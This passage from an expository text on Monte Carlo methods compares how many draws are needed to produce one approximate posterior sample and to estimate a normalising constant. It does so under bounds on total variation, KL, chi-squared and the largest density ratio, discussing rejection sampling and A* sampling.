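Bounds on a divergence are sometimes easier to obtain, and the worst case for each is again a rare region. Suppose Q puts mass ε on a region where the ratio is R. The region's probability under P is ε/R, so it contributes about εf(R)/R to the f-divergence. If the divergence is D, R can be as large as the solution of f(R)/R = D/ε. It takes about R/ε draws from P to land in the region once.

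For KL, f(R)/R is about ln R, so R is exp(KL/ε) and the number of draws needed is of order exp(KL/ε)/ε, up to a constant in the exponent. For chi-squared, f(R)/R is about R, so the number of draws is of order χ²/ε². In the example, with a 5% tolerance, the KL formula gives 3 million draws before constants, and the chi-squared formula gives 40,000.

The sample size exp(KL/ε)/ε is much larger than the exp(KL) of Chatterjee and Diaconis, but it applies to every pair of distributions with the given KL divergence, including pairs whose divergence comes entirely from a small region.

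Bounding a divergence stronger than chi-squared, such as a Rényi divergence of order above 2, does not reduce the number of draws below order 1/ε² for small ε. Even if the ratio never exceeds 4, estimating Z can be as hard as estimating the bias of a coin, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. For orders α between 1 and 2, the number of draws grows like $\varepsilon^{-\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$. (Block and Shetty print $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$, which would be below 1/ε².) A bound on total variation does not guarantee that any finite number of draws is enough, because Q may put mass where P has none.

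### Drawing a sample is cheaper than estimating the constant

Sometimes the analyst wants a single parameter value distributed approximately like the posterior. If w never exceeds a known M, John von Neumann's rejection sampling, from 1951, produces a value distributed exactly like the posterior. It accepts each draw from P with probability w/M. An accepted draw has distribution Q, and on average one draw in M is accepted. In the running example, the analyst accepts a prior draw with probability equal to its likelihood divided by the maximum likelihood. The acceptance rate is 12%, so 24 draws include at least one accepted draw with probability 0.95. Estimating the evidence with a standard error of 5% takes about 2,000 draws.

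If w has no upper limit, or a very large one, the analyst can target Q restricted to the region where w ≤ M. The total variation distance between this distribution and Q is exactly the mass left out, Q(w > M). *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) uses this to show that about M ln(1/ε) draws are enough if that mass is of order ε. *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions* (2025) applies the same idea to regression with a prior that sets many coefficients to zero. It restricts the posterior to a region of high probability where its unnormalised density ratio to a simpler distribution lies between 1/C and C. A total variation error of δ then requires on the order of C² ln(1/δ) draws.

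Block and Polyanskiy also prove that no other way of choosing among the draws does much better in the worst case. Whatever rule is used to pick one of N draws, the chance that the chosen draw lies in a given region is at most N times the region's probability under P. In the two-region example, the chosen draw must land in A with probability at least 0.05 for its distribution to be within 0.05 of Q, which takes at least 500 draws. Picking the draw with the largest weight reaches that probability with 513 draws.

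Ordinary rejection sampling can use the likelihood itself, without Z, if the analyst knows an upper limit on it. The truncated version cuts off at a level of w, and turning that level into a level of the likelihood takes the unknown Z. Block and Shetty avoid this problem with an existing algorithm called A* sampling:

1. Draw θ₁, …, θ_N from P.
2. Generate increasing times T₁ < T₂ < … whose gaps are independent exponential variables with mean 1.
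3. Keep the θᵢ with the smallest value of Tᵢ divided by its likelihood.

An unknown Z rescales all these values equally, so it does not affect the choice. With infinitely many draws, the chosen θ has exactly the distribution Q, because the pairs (Tᵢ, θᵢ) are points of a Poisson process with intensity dt·P(dθ), and dividing each time by w turns this into ds·Q(dθ). Stopping after N draws causes an error only if the point that would have been chosen comes later, which is unlikely unless w is large there. Block and Shetty show that 2M ln(3/ε) draws are enough if Cov_M is at most ε/3.

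In the two-region example, sampling takes 8,200 draws at ε = 0.05 and 11,400 at ε = 0.01, while estimating Z takes about 40,000 and a million. The table shows the number of draws needed in general, up to logarithms and constants, including constants in the exponents.

| What the analyst can bound | One approximate sample | Normalising constant |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | no finite number | no finite number |
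| KL divergence | exp(KL/ε) | exp(KL/ε)/ε |
| Chi-squared divergence | χ²/ε | χ²/ε² |
| Largest density ratio M | M | M/ε² |

Sampling takes fewer draws than estimating Z because it depends on the coverage at only one level. The analyst may ignore a region of mass ε and needs only one suitable draw from the rest. To estimate Z, the analyst must also measure the mass of the rare regions. In the two-region example, this takes about 4 points from A for a 5% error and 100 for a 1% error. In many counting problems in computer science, sampling and estimation are about equally hard, because samples from a sequence of smaller problems yield the count. Block and Shetty's setting has no such structure.

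KL has a more direct meaning for sampling than for estimation. Chatterjee and Diaconis note that Freer, Mansinghka and Roy had found a link, before either group's work, between KL divergence and the amount of computation needed for rejection sampling from a Bayesian posterior. *Adaptive Greedy Rejection Sampling* (2023) bounds the average logarithm of the number of proposals by KL + 1 + ln 2 for a variant that adapts its acceptance rule as it runs. In the two-region example the bound is 2.3 nats, so the geometric mean is at most about 10 proposals. But the sampler typically needs hundreds or thousands of proposals when its output lies in A, which happens one time in ten, and averaging logarithms hides these long runs.

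Estimating posterior averages can still take many proposals, even though the sample above takes few. Estimating a posterior probability of one half with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 independent posterior draws. In the two-region example, ordinary rejection sampling with M = 1,000 needs about 100,000 proposals to produce those draws. Importance sampling keeps every draw and reaches the same standard error with about 10,000, if the event is equally likely inside and outside A.
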